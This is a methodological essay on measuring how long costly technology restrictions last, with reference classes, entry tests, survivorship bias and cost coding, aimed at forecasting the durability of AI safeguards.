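# Measuring how long costly technology restrictions last: reference class, coding scheme and forecasts for AI safeguards

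## What claim is being tested, and what counts as a restriction?

Governments, professions and companies sometimes forbid or limit a technology that works and that people want to use. For example, a US state bans new nuclear plants, a drug regulator stops a line of vaccine trials, or an AI company promises not to release a model above some level of danger until it has certain protections in place. Such restrictions are costly because people go without a benefit they could have had, and this gives somebody a reason to push for repeal. Some still last for decades, while others disappear within a few years. To find out which is usual, a researcher can record when past restrictions started and ended, then calculate what share remained in force after five, ten or twenty years.

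Some people believe AI is so useful that developers and governments will sooner or later give up every limit on it. If they are right, there is little point in designing safeguards that burden users at all. Their case rests mostly on general argument and a few remembered examples. Testing it properly requires a more definite claim and a rule for deciding which past restrictions are relevant.

### Where the claim comes from

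In the 2000s and early 2010s, many people who discussed advanced AI expected developers to isolate it. This was usually called "boxing", and it meant running the system on a computer with almost no channels to the outside world and letting a few trusted people talk to it. A related proposal was the "oracle", a system that only answers questions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists both as safety proposals, but notes that a box may fail to hold a highly intelligent system and may suit more limited ones better. One variant in the review encrypts the whole system, so its answers are unreadable until a human with the key decrypts them.

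In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall sceptics telling them that nobody would be dumb enough to give a powerful AI much freedom of action. They replied that a fully sealed AI is "safe, but useless". Companies now let their models run code and browse the web, and they sell assistants that read a customer's email and calendar, because that kind of access makes money. This episode is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because the sceptics were predicting how developers would behave, and there was no restriction in place for developers to abandon.

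Gwern Branwen makes the economic case for agent AIs in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI supplies information and leaves the action to a human, while an agent AI acts by itself. Keeping a human in the process slows it down. By Amdahl's law, if the human takes up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A human who accounts for half the delay in a trading system therefore caps the gain at a factor of two. As the machine improves, a rule that requires human approval can waste a much larger share of the time, even if the rule stays the same. If a machine needs nine seconds and its human overseer one, removing the human saves a tenth of the time, but once the machine needs only one second, removing the human saves half. Branwen adds that agents also learn better, since they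 can choose which data to examine and how long to compute. He grants that law and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, and insists only that "the pressure will always be there".

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes further. Written by the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, it compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". It notes that inventors often reach the same device independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone, and lists restrictions that failed. These examples mix several kinds of failure, and only one shows how long a rule stayed in force: US controls on strong encryption, which by the paper's account collapsed within five years. British machinery designs were smuggled abroad while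 exporting the machines was still illegal, so that rule was evaded. Catholic monarchies licensed the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism, so that rule missed its purpose.

Bruce Schneier makes a political version of the argument in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He predicts that the money in AI companies will make even national regulation in the United States ineffective.

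In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) disputes the premise that economic forces are so strong. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, and she suspects that people tend to treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for years when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but by her account nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

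### The terms

These disagreements are hard to settle in everyday language, so the rest of the discussion uses a few words in a fixed sense.

- A *restriction* is a dated rule or public commitment by which someone forbids or limits a use of a technology that is feasible and wanted. The definition covers limits because, as *An anatomy of digital technology bans* observes, the measures that people call bans rarely amount to complete prohibitions.
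- The *usefulness cost* of a restriction is the benefit that users or makers forgo because of it, compared with the same technology unrestricted. A coding assistant that must ask permission before every command may still save its user ten hours a week. If it would save fourteen without asking, the cost is four hours.
- The *enforcer* is whoever can punish a breach of the restriction or decide to end it. For a statute this means a legislature, a regulator or a court. For a voluntary promise it is often the company that made the promise.
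- A *lapse* is the event that a study counts as the end. It may be abandonment, meaning that the enforcer withdraws the restriction or stops applying it while people still can and want to do the restricted thing. It may also be a weakening that goes past a threshold fixed in advance.
- The *hazard* is the chance that a restriction lapses in a given period, if it has lasted until then. If 40 restrictions are in force on 1 January and four lapse during the year, the hazard for that year is 4/40, or 10%. The next year's calculation starts from the remaining 36.
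- A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose record one uses to judge a new case.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that usefulness wins can mean different things. The universal version is that every restriction that sacrifices substantial usefulness eventually ends. Barnett and his co-founders hold a view close to this, at least for technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. The graded version is that the hazard of a restriction ending rises with the usefulness it sacrifices, so restrictions that sacrifice more tend to end sooner. The conditional version is that lost usefulness raises the hazard mainly where enforcement is weak, and a strong enforcer can offset the effect.

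The universal version of the claim, "every restriction ends", does not distinguish short-lived restrictions from long-lived ones, and no amount of data can fix that. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the share of restrictions still in force after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero for any *h* above zero. At a hazard of 10% a year, half the restrictions are gone in under seven years, and 35% remain after ten. At 1% a year, it takes about 69 years for half to go, and 90% remain after ten. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a safeguard for the next decade needs to know the hazard rate.

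Human cloning illustrates the defect. Barnett and colleagues concede that the worldwide halt to cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. That is a reasonable point, but they don't say how many years would have to pass before they accepted the counterexample, so they could give the same reply after two generations or five.

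A time limit makes the claim testable: every restriction above a stated cost lapses within *T* years of its start. A single restriction still in force at *T* would refute this, even if it were an unusual case, so a fairer target may be the near-universal claim that at least 90% lapse within, say, 20 years. Either test should count only restrictions adopted at least *T* years ago, since a younger one could not yet have lasted that long. Suppose six of 20 such restrictions are still in force. If the true survival rate were 10% and the cases were independent, six or more would survive in only about one in a hundred samples of that size.

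Single examples cannot refute the graded version, since it allows some costly restrictions to last and some low-cost ones to fail. It is wrong if costly restrictions lapse at the same rate as low-cost ones, or last longer, in a sample large enough to reveal a difference of a size stated beforehand. Barnett and his colleagues explain the fate of nuclear power in the United States by arguing that a technology is easy to restrain where substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price. For this test, their explanation predicts that restrictions on technologies with good substitutes will outlast the others.

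Testing the conditional version requires comparing costly restrictions with less costly ones twice, once under weak enforcers and once under strong ones. For example, under weak enforcers the less costly restrictions might lapse at 5% a year and the costly ones at 20%. If the conditional version is right, the gap should be much narrower under strong enforcers, perhaps 4% against 6%. If it were still 5% against 20%, the conditional version would be false. Ignoring enforcement can also spoil the test of the graded version. Legislators may give the strongest enforcers to the restrictions that most people would like to break, and then a simple comparison by cost could show no difference even though cost matters a great deal. Schneier's prediction adds a complication, because if money can weaken the regulator, an enforcer's strength is itself partly a result of usefulness pressure, the push to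 loosen a restriction that comes from its cost.

### The reference class problem

Suppose an AI company has promised not to release any model above a certain capability without specified security measures, and we want to estimate how likely the promise is to lapse within five years. The promise is a voluntary corporate pledge, a safety rule for a technology with military uses, a limit the company can lift itself, and a burden on a firm with fierce competitors. Each description suggests a different set of past cases to compare it with, and the lapse rates in those sets may be very different.

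Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that it affects more than the people who define probability as a frequency. Those who treat probability as a degree of belief also face a form of it if they want their probabilities to guide decisions, because they must choose which facts about the case to condition on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that purely statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. A study of restrictions can therefore get its rates right across hundreds of rules and still leave room for dispute over what probability to assign to one particular safeguard.

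A statistical rule can make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts use one, and a University of Kent blog post on his paper identifies the Akaike information criterion as the main option. The criterion scores each way of grouping the cases as 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of quantities the grouping has to estimate and *L* measures how well it fits the data. The grouping with the lowest score is chosen, so a finer grouping, which has more quantities to estimate, must fit markedly better. This makes the choice consistent, but the criterion can compare only groupings that somebody has coded, and with few cases it will usually favour coarse ones.

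The greater danger is choosing the reference class after seeing the results. Barnett and his co-founders recommend looking at nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, because power has substitutes, and they exclude cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. These exclusions remove the two restrictions that the essay itself had raised as objections. The same reasoning would have given a fair test if Barnett and his co-founders had first written down "technologies with quick, large advantages and no close substitute" and then gathered every restriction that fits.

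So the remedy is to choose the reference class before collecting outcomes, and to report results for several nested classes side by side, from broadest to narrowest. The figures below are invented to illustrate such a report.

| Class | Cases | Lapsed within five years | Rate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costly technology restrictions | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24–36% |
| Those that companies imposed on themselves | 60 | 27 | 45% | 32–58% |
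| Those that AI companies imposed on themselves | 12 | 7 | 58% | 30–86% |

The broad class gives a precise estimate of something only loosely related to the AI company's promise, while the narrow class covers the right kind of promise but rules out almost nothing. Printing all three rows, rather than one, lets readers judge for themselves how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

### Four entry tests

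A reference class also needs a rule for which cases to include. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected several dozen candidate cases of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the site Verfassungsblog, and the research group AI Impacts keeps another list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Both lists are good places to look for cases, but they are broad, and a technology can go unused for many reasons. To count as evidence on how long restrictions last, a candidate should pass four tests.

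1. There is a dated rule: someone adopted a text or made a public commitment on a day that a researcher can find.
2. The technology was feasible while the rule stood. A ban on a machine that nobody can yet build starts to count on the day somebody can.
3. Somebody wanted to use it, and left evidence of wanting to, such as an application, a lawsuit, lobbying, earlier use, or use across the border.
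4. Somebody was able to enforce the rule or end it.

A restriction's lifetime can't be measured without a date. If nobody could use the technology, or nobody wanted to, the rule faced no pressure. None of the tests depends on whether the restriction survived, which is essential because selecting cases by survival would settle the result in advance.

Here is how five well-known candidates fare.

| Candidate as usually described | Dated rule | Feasible | Wanted | Enforcer | Result |
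|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle, unused until 1733 | no | yes | no | no | out |
| French hovertrain, dropped in 1974 | no | yes | yes | no | out |
| Tokugawa firearms ban, 250 years | no | yes | yes | yes | out, though local rules may enter |
| Chlorofluorocarbons, 1985 to present | unstated | yes | yes | yes | in, once restated as a national law |
| Human challenge trials, 1974 to present | no | yes | yes | yes | out, though a specific ban may enter |

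John Kay's flying shuttle improved the loom by adding two wooden boxes to catch the shuttle, the piece that carries the thread from side to side, and a string to jerk it across. Weavers could have built it thousands of years earlier, but the historian Anton Howes argues in *Is innovation in human nature* that the idea never occurred to them. Maas lists the shuttle among opportunities that people failed to notice, so he is not claiming that a rule held it back. But Howes also says the device was "technically illegal because it saved labour" when it appeared. If so, the English rule against such devices could be a separate case, with a lifetime that starts when the rule began, not five thousand years earlier. Maas's odder example is England's mechanised sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The belief worked like a ban,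 but there was no law to repeal, and the sawmills also fail the first test.

France's hovertrain, the Aérotrain, ran on a cushion of air and set speed records. According to Popular Science's *The world’s first ‘hovertrain’ could reach speeds of 270 mph*, it was hard to sell in cities because it was noisy and needed its own concrete track. According to Complete France's *Back to the future*, its developer, Jean Bertin, had a signed contract for a line outside Paris in June 1974, but the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, cancelled the project in July. Although we know who made this decision and when, it does not count as a restriction, because the state only stopped buying hovertrains and did not forbid anyone to build one. If such decisions counted, every cancelled public project would be a restriction, and the study would end up measuring budget decisions.

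Historians say the Tokugawa firearms ban, which Maas lists as a 250-year prohibition by Japan's military government, did not happen. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) traces the story to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians reject it. The ordinance that writers usually cite dates from 1588, before the Tokugawa government existed. Its first article orders peasants to give up firearms along with other weapons, but its second mentions only swords. The ordinance's main purpose was to stop peasants from carrying swords. Peasants in the major parts of one domain, Kumamoto, owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 firearms and the warrior class had 200.

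Early modern Japan did regulate guns. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes tight restrictions on making and owning weapons, and Enomoto notes that the rules often differed between domains. A single domain's licensing rule could therefore enter the data if someone can date it. Mistakenly counting a 250-year ban would distort the results considerably. If it were added to ten restrictions that lasted 15 years on average, the average lifetime would rise from 15 years to 36.

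AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray propellants that damage the ozone layer, among plausible cases it has not investigated. The entry gives a substance, "many actors" and a starting year, but no rule. A rule is easy to supply here, because the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut production and national laws carried it out. Companies were already making and selling the chemicals, and governments could punish those that continued. Each national law passes all four tests.

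In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that forgoing these trials during COVID-19 lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion in value and 100,000 to a million lives, so they would clearly have been useful. It dates the restraint from 1974, when the US National Research Act created institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. However, the act did not prohibit challenge trials. A board can reject one proposal and accept the next, so its rejection is not a rule whose duration can be measured. Grace mentions a case much closer to a measurable restriction, the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, when the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban covered ordinary vaccine trials rather than challenge trials, but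 it was a prohibition by a regulator, and it ended. A researcher would still have to find the exact dates.

The tests exclude restraint that nobody wrote down, some of which could outlast many statutes. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is on the AI Impacts list because opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments. An informal taboo like this has no clear start date, and often no one has the authority to end it, so we can only guess how long it will last. Survival rates from a study that uses these tests therefore apply only to written restrictions, and they may understate how much restraint there is.

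### What counts as one case

One case is one rule on one activity in one jurisdiction or company. A treaty that 40 countries put into national law counts as 40 cases, and a law that limits both the sale and the export of a chip counts as two. If a company reissues a policy with the same limit on the same activity, the old case continues. Counting a new case would make each routine update look like the end of one restriction and the start of another.

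The choice of what to count as one restriction can greatly change the lapse rate, especially for AI companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on dangerous capabilities), because one document can hold many commitments. Suppose four companies each publish a single commitment and keep it, while a fifth publishes a policy with 16 clauses covering four activities and later withdraws it. A count by document gives one lapse in five, or 20%, and a count by clause gives 16 in 20, or 80%. The definition above treats the fifth company's four activities as separate cases, which gives four lapses in eight, or 50%. If the fifth company had deleted only one clause, the rate would be 5% by clause, but still 20% by document if any deletion counts as the end of the document.

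The definition stops a researcher from choosing between 20%, 50% and 80% after seeing which one suits the argument, but it does not make 50% the true figure. Four cases that one board ended in a single decision are not four independent pieces of evidence. One check is to give every document the same total weight, so that each of the fifth company's four cases counts for a quarter. The rate then falls back to 20%. A study should print both figures, because a gap this wide means that one company's decision is driving the result.

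## How can cases be collected without favouring survivors or failures?

Much of the argument about technology restrictions relies on lists of cases that came to mind. Barnett and his co-founders remembered restrictions that failed, while other people have looked for restraint that held. Neither kind of list can yield a survival rate, because the share of lasting restrictions in it mostly reflects how its compilers searched.

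### Two lists of restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case if somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. Staff looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose a promising one and answered a standard set of questions about it. Jeffrey Heninger finished three case studies this way, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). AI Impacts lists eleven other plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships and fracking.

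The project aims to learn how people can maintain restraint despite strong incentives, so it makes sense to study cases where they did. But its definition excludes a case where someone held back for six years and then went ahead, because they did pursue the technology. All three investigated cases run "to present", so a survival rate calculated from them would be 100% even if most restrictions eventually end.

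Matthijs Maas has searched more widely. In online comments about his project, he puts his longlist at about 160 candidate cases, each with his own subjective rating of how strong the restraint was and how far it carries over to advanced AI. He includes delays that ended, such as the flying shuttle's, so the list is not made up purely of survivors. But he was still searching for restraint, so he would probably miss a rule that a government repealed before it had held anything back. Maas calls the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a primer on unfinished research, and he warns that many cases need further analysis. Such analysis can change the picture of a case considerably, as it did for the Tokugawa firearms ban.

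In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms treaties more easily than technologies that nobody built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or know that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas adds that people who do come across such a case tend to assume the technology would never have worked. He concludes that he may have undercounted cases of restraint in his own survey.

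Many cases of successful restraint have probably been forgotten, but so have many failures. A town that banned a technology and lifted the ban eight months later leaves very little for historians to find. Calculating a survival rate requires counting both successes and failures, and nobody knows which group has more forgotten cases. Expanding the list from 160 cases to 500 would not help if the extra cases came from the same kind of search.

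### Do government agencies ever die?

A dispute about US government agencies shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that few of the old ones had gone. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis instead followed each agency created between 1946 and 1997 from its start. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but it is actually 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

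Later sources give three different death rates for the agencies Kaufman studied. Lewis writes that Kaufman examined 421 agencies and that 27 of them ended, which would be 6%. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15% of the agencies alive in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013), a review of 33 studies, gives 27%. Lewis's count and the 15% are consistent if 27 of the roughly 180 agencies that existed in 1923 ended, and the other 240 or so were newer agencies that Kaufman found only in 1973. The newer agencies were counted only because they were alive in 1973, so they could not have been recorded as deaths. They therefore do not belong in the denominator, and 15% is the better figure. The 27% appears to be the number of deaths misreported as a percentage.

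Comparing two dates also leaves out every agency that started after 1923 and ended before 1973. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations from the New Deal, the programmes launched in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. By their dates, 43 of the 63 had ended by 1965, so none of those 43 would appear in a snapshot of 1923 or 1973. That is more deaths among agencies created in four years than Kaufman found over fifty, although he covered only the executive departments and some of these agencies were outside them. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts, so snapshots fifty years apart will miss many terminations.

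The two studies observed agencies for different lengths of time, so yearly death rates are a fairer comparison than the raw percentages. Kaufman's loss of 15% over fifty years is about 0.3% a year. Lewis recorded 251 deaths in 6,550 agency-years, where each calendar year in which he observed an agency counts as one agency-year. That is 3.8% a year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate, for the same national government.

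Sampling does not explain all of this difference. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity", and departments may protect their agencies better than independent bodies can protect themselves. But the definition of death also changed. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared, whereas Lewis also counted one that had changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff carried on. In 1949, for example, the National Archives moved into another agency, gained new duties and became the National Archives and Records Service. Lewis treats this as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues treat it as the old one because it kept its leader, building and staff. They warn that Lewis's criteria produce significantly more births and deaths.

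Their own results suggest that the definition is not the main explanation. Under their narrower rule, 47 of the 63 New Deal organisations had still ended by 2007, though these organisations may not be typical because they all began during an economic crisis. Studies that follow agencies from their start also don't always find a high death rate. Glor describes a German study that counted 140 new federal agencies and only 22 deaths between 1949 and 2006.

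### Why a snapshot favours the long-lived

The longer something lasts, the more likely a snapshot is to include it, a problem statisticians call length bias. Suppose governments adopt ten rules a year, of which five last two years and five last twenty. After a few decades, a researcher who lists every rule in force on one day will find 10 short-lived rules (five from each of the past two years) and 100 long-lived ones (five from each of the past twenty).

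| | Rules adopted in one year | Rules in force on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 5 | 10 |
| Last 20 years | 5 | 100 |
| Share that last 20 years | 50% | 91% |
| Average total lifetime | 11 years | 18 years |
| Still in force five years later | 50% | 68% |

Her list is accurate and complete for that day, but it would lead her to conclude that nine rules in ten are built to last. Tracking the listed rules over time would not correct this bias. After five years, all ten short-lived rules and a quarter of the 100 long-lived ones would have ended, leaving 75 of 110, or 68%, while the true five-year survival rate for newly adopted rules is 50%.

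Collecting only rules that have ended produces the opposite error. Repeals are easy to find because they make news, but a list of repealed rules always has a survival rate of zero. Its average lifetime can also mislead. If governments had started adopting the rules in this example only five years ago, every rule that had ended by now would be a two-year rule. The researcher would report an average lifetime of two years, although half of the rules will last for twenty. The same problem affects any study of a young field, such as AI policy, that looks only at rules that have already ended.

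### Start from a register

To avoid favouring survivors or failures, researchers can select cases by when they began. They pick a period, take every restriction adopted in it from a register kept for another purpose, such as a record of all new laws, and follow each one to the same closing date. The keeper of such a register has no stake in which restrictions last. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of the federal government. Its appendix, *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* (1996), covers changes since 4 March 1933. The government publishes the appendix so that readers can find out what became of an office, and a study of lifetimes needs the same information.

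A register can miss organisations that closed before its first edition. The manual first appeared in 1935, and Boin and colleagues drew their New Deal organisations from the editions of 1935 to 1937. The earliest death on their list is in 1935. The list omits the Civil Works Administration, a huge job-creation programme that opened in November 1933 and closed the following year. Even a careful cohort can therefore lose its shortest-lived organisations. A researcher can avoid this by starting the study period no earlier than the register.

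Legislatures print each year's laws in volumes, which are the natural register for statutes. The US state bans on new nuclear plants can be traced through these volumes. Companies' promises have no such register, so anyone studying AI developers' safety frameworks has to build one from dated copies of the documents.

### A worked example: local moratoria

US local governments also have no shared register of moratoria, which are temporary bans on some kind of new development while officials write permanent rules. A moratorium may be recorded only in a line of meeting minutes. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) is an inventory of moratoria on data centres, solar and wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mines, with 222 entries in 30 states drawn from about 4,400 documents. Most moratoria are meant to end within a year or so, so they are poor evidence of how long a permanent restriction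 would last. But the inventory is an unusually useful model for collecting cases, because Bommarito published his search procedure along with his results.

Bommarito assigned each state to AI research agents, which searched town websites, the online portals where councils post agendas, board minutes, legislative databases, court records and news archives. According to the project's *Methodology* page, the agents saved every original document with its web address and download time, and a separate web search for each state found documents they had missed. One language model then sorted the files and marked 709 as related to moratoria. A larger model extracted about 60 pieces of information from each. Bommarito reviewed the extracted records by hand and reclassified or removed six, including a permanent ban and a proposal that had been voted down. He treated news reports as leads to verify,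 and flagged the 12 entries for which he found no better source.

His rules for what counts as one entry are close to the ones this study needs. According to the *Codebook*, an extension updates the existing row, but a new moratorium after a lapsed one gets its own row. Oliver County in North Dakota has three rows. Each row also records a status.

| Status in April 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Active | about 137 |
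| Extended past the original end date and in force | about 11 |
| Ended, with a permanent ordinance in its place | about 27 |
| Expired, with no known replacement | about 18 |
| Repealed before its end date | about 5 |
| Proposed but not in force | about 24 |

Excluding proposals, the file lists about 198 moratoria that took effect, so Bommarito's figure of at least 222 communities that had enacted one is too high. Two of the 222 rows also combine several instruments, one covering other reported moratoria in Michigan and one covering proposed or rejected pauses in Maryland. Bommarito counts 213 instruments with a recorded date, at least 15 more than took effect, so some of those dates must belong to proposals. Anyone who reuses the file should filter by status before counting.

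Of the 198 or so that took effect, about 148 were still in force. This 75% is not a survival rate, because Bommarito dates 130 of the instruments to the first four months of 2026, so most had barely had time to end. The 50 endings also differ in meaning. Only five local governments repealed a moratorium early, and a permanent ordinance that replaces one may be stricter or looser than the pause it follows. It would be better to take the 59 instruments dated 2025, remove any that never took effect, and trace the rest to the end of 2027.

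In *Known gaps and limitations* (2026), Bommarito describes what an inventory of moratoria leaves out. Small townships often put nothing online, and some portals block automated visitors. He calls the inventory a lower bound on the number of moratoria and warns against treating it as a probability sample. Two of the gaps make lifetimes especially hard to measure. In McDowell County, North Carolina, the online minutes begin in May 2023, after the moratorium did, so its start date is unknown. In nearby Madison County the moratorium "most likely lapsed without replacement", but nobody seems to have recorded it. Adopting a moratorium takes a public vote, but one can expire without any action, so researchers will find starts more easily than expiries. If they assume that a moratorium with no recorded end is still in force, they will overstate survival. They should code such a case as unknown and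 calculate the survival rate twice, counting unknown cases first as still in force and then as ended.

The search can also reintroduce length bias. Each time a moratorium is extended, it appears in another agenda and another set of minutes, and perhaps in the local paper, so a search has many more chances to find a three-year ban than one that ends after 90 days. Reading all the minutes of a fixed set of councils would avoid this, but it would take much more work per case.

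The inventory is also going out of date quickly. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centres. An undated headline in The Information, *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, gives a larger total than Bommarito's.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

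A second person searching independently can add cases, and the overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many cases both people missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

If one researcher finds 60 restrictions and another finds 40, with 24 on both lists, the first has found 60% of the second's cases. If she also found 60% of all restrictions, there are about 100 in total. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of cases they share. Together the researchers have found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different cases, so about 24 are missing from both lists. With lists this short, the 95% range for the total is roughly 80 to 120.

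The method depends on matching cases correctly. Some Ohio townships in different counties share a name, and Bommarito had to correct four that his software had put in the wrong county. If the researchers failed to match four of their 24 shared cases, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 120.

The estimate also depends on the searches being independent, which is harder to arrange. If both researchers rely on newspapers, they will find the same well-publicised cases and miss restrictions that never made the news, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Bommarito took his baseline for solar and wind moratoria from the databases of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, so comparing his list with those databases would partly compare the databases with themselves. The AI Impacts and Maas lists would also make a poor pair, because both grew out of discussion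 among people worried about AI, and both include Excalibur, an American missile defence project. A better second list would come from a different kind of record, such as developers' lawsuits or the files of a state planning office, and would cover the same period under the same definition.

The most valuable step in a study of survival is to make the estimate separately for short-lived and long-lived cases. The invented figures below split the same two lists this way.

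| | First list | Second list | On both | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted under two years | 18 | 12 | 3 | 27 | 72 |
| Lasted two years or more | 42 | 28 | 21 | 49 | 56 |
| Both groups together | 60 | 40 | 24 | 76 | 128 |

Of the 76 cases the researchers found, 49 (64%) lasted at least two years. Estimating the numbers of long-lived and short-lived cases separately lowers that share to 56 of 128 (44%). It also raises the estimated total from 100 to 128, because long-lived cases are easier to find and had inflated the overlap between the lists. The estimate of 72 short-lived cases is shaky because it rests on only three shared cases, but the split still shows that the original lists over-represented long-lived cases.

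### Restrictions that nobody adopts

Even a perfect register contains only restrictions that somebody adopted, and the costliest proposals may be missing because usefulness pressure can defeat a restriction before it takes effect. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres on 14 April 2026, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). By June, 14 states had considered or were considering one, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Most such bills had failed, according to the Uptime Institute's *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (2026). New York did adopt a statewide moratorium, but Aton found other states reluctant to follow. Well over a hundred towns and counties passed their own. A statewide pause burdens developers more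 than a local one because they can't avoid it by building in the next township.

Costly restrictions can look more durable than they are if only states with firm support adopt them. Suppose 100 states consider the same expensive ban. In 90 of them support is thin, and the ban would fall within five years. In the other ten support is firm, and it would last. If only those ten adopt the ban, the register shows ten bans, all of which survived. Had all 100 adopted it, 90% of the bans would have lapsed. A comparison of costly and less costly restrictions could then find no difference in survival, and a researcher might reject the graded version of the claim even though cost had kept 90 of the 100 states from adopting the ban.

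Restrictions that were adopted are a reasonable comparison for judging whether an existing safeguard will last, because that safeguard was also adopted. They are a much worse guide for a proposed restriction costlier than any now in force, because the few comparable cases come from places where support was unusually strong.

Keeping a second register for proposals would partly solve this problem. Bommarito's inventory includes pending local moratoria, and he tracks 413 state bills from 2025 and 2026 in a separate file, though some of those would forbid moratoria rather than impose them. If the register recorded each proposal's cost and outcome, a study could report both the share of costly proposals that became rules and the share of those rules that lasted. It would still omit restrictions that nobody proposed because they had no chance of adoption.

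## How is the usefulness cost of a restriction coded?

To test whether costlier restrictions end sooner, a study needs a cost figure for every restriction on its register. Few restrictions come with one, so the coder, the person who turns documents into data, usually has to estimate it from records kept for other purposes.

### Whose loss, and compared with what?

Economists measure the cost of something by the best opportunity given up to get it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) apply this to government rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The cost of a rule is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Nobody can observe both, so even an estimate made years later depends on a guess about what people would have done without the rule.

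The codebook should therefore specify what the restricted technology is compared with. A sensible choice is the same technology as it would have been available on that date without this restriction but with every other rule in place. Nuclear power shows why the other rules matter. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's summary, attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American plants to safety regulation. If a state also bans new plants, the ban itself may sacrifice little usefulness, because the plants would be so expensive anyway. This study should count only that smaller loss, because a utility deciding whether to fight the ban will consider what it could build under the remaining safety rules.

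The coder also has to decide whose loss to count. Compliance cost is what people spend to obey, for example on filters, staff and paperwork. The cost to the restricted party adds lost sales and worse products to that spending, and subtracts anything the party gains. The cost to society adds everyone else's losses and subtracts the harm the rule prevents.

Usefulness pressure comes mainly from the restricted party's own losses, because that party notices them and would benefit directly from repeal. Society may have lost trillions of dollars by forgoing human challenge trials during COVID-19, but AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value. If so, neither company had much reason to fight for the trials. A restricted party can even profit. The chemical company du Pont owned patents on several promising substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and Harrington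 and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win market share. A coder who recorded only du Pont's compliance spending could therefore wrongly expect the company to push for repeal.

### Where the evidence comes from

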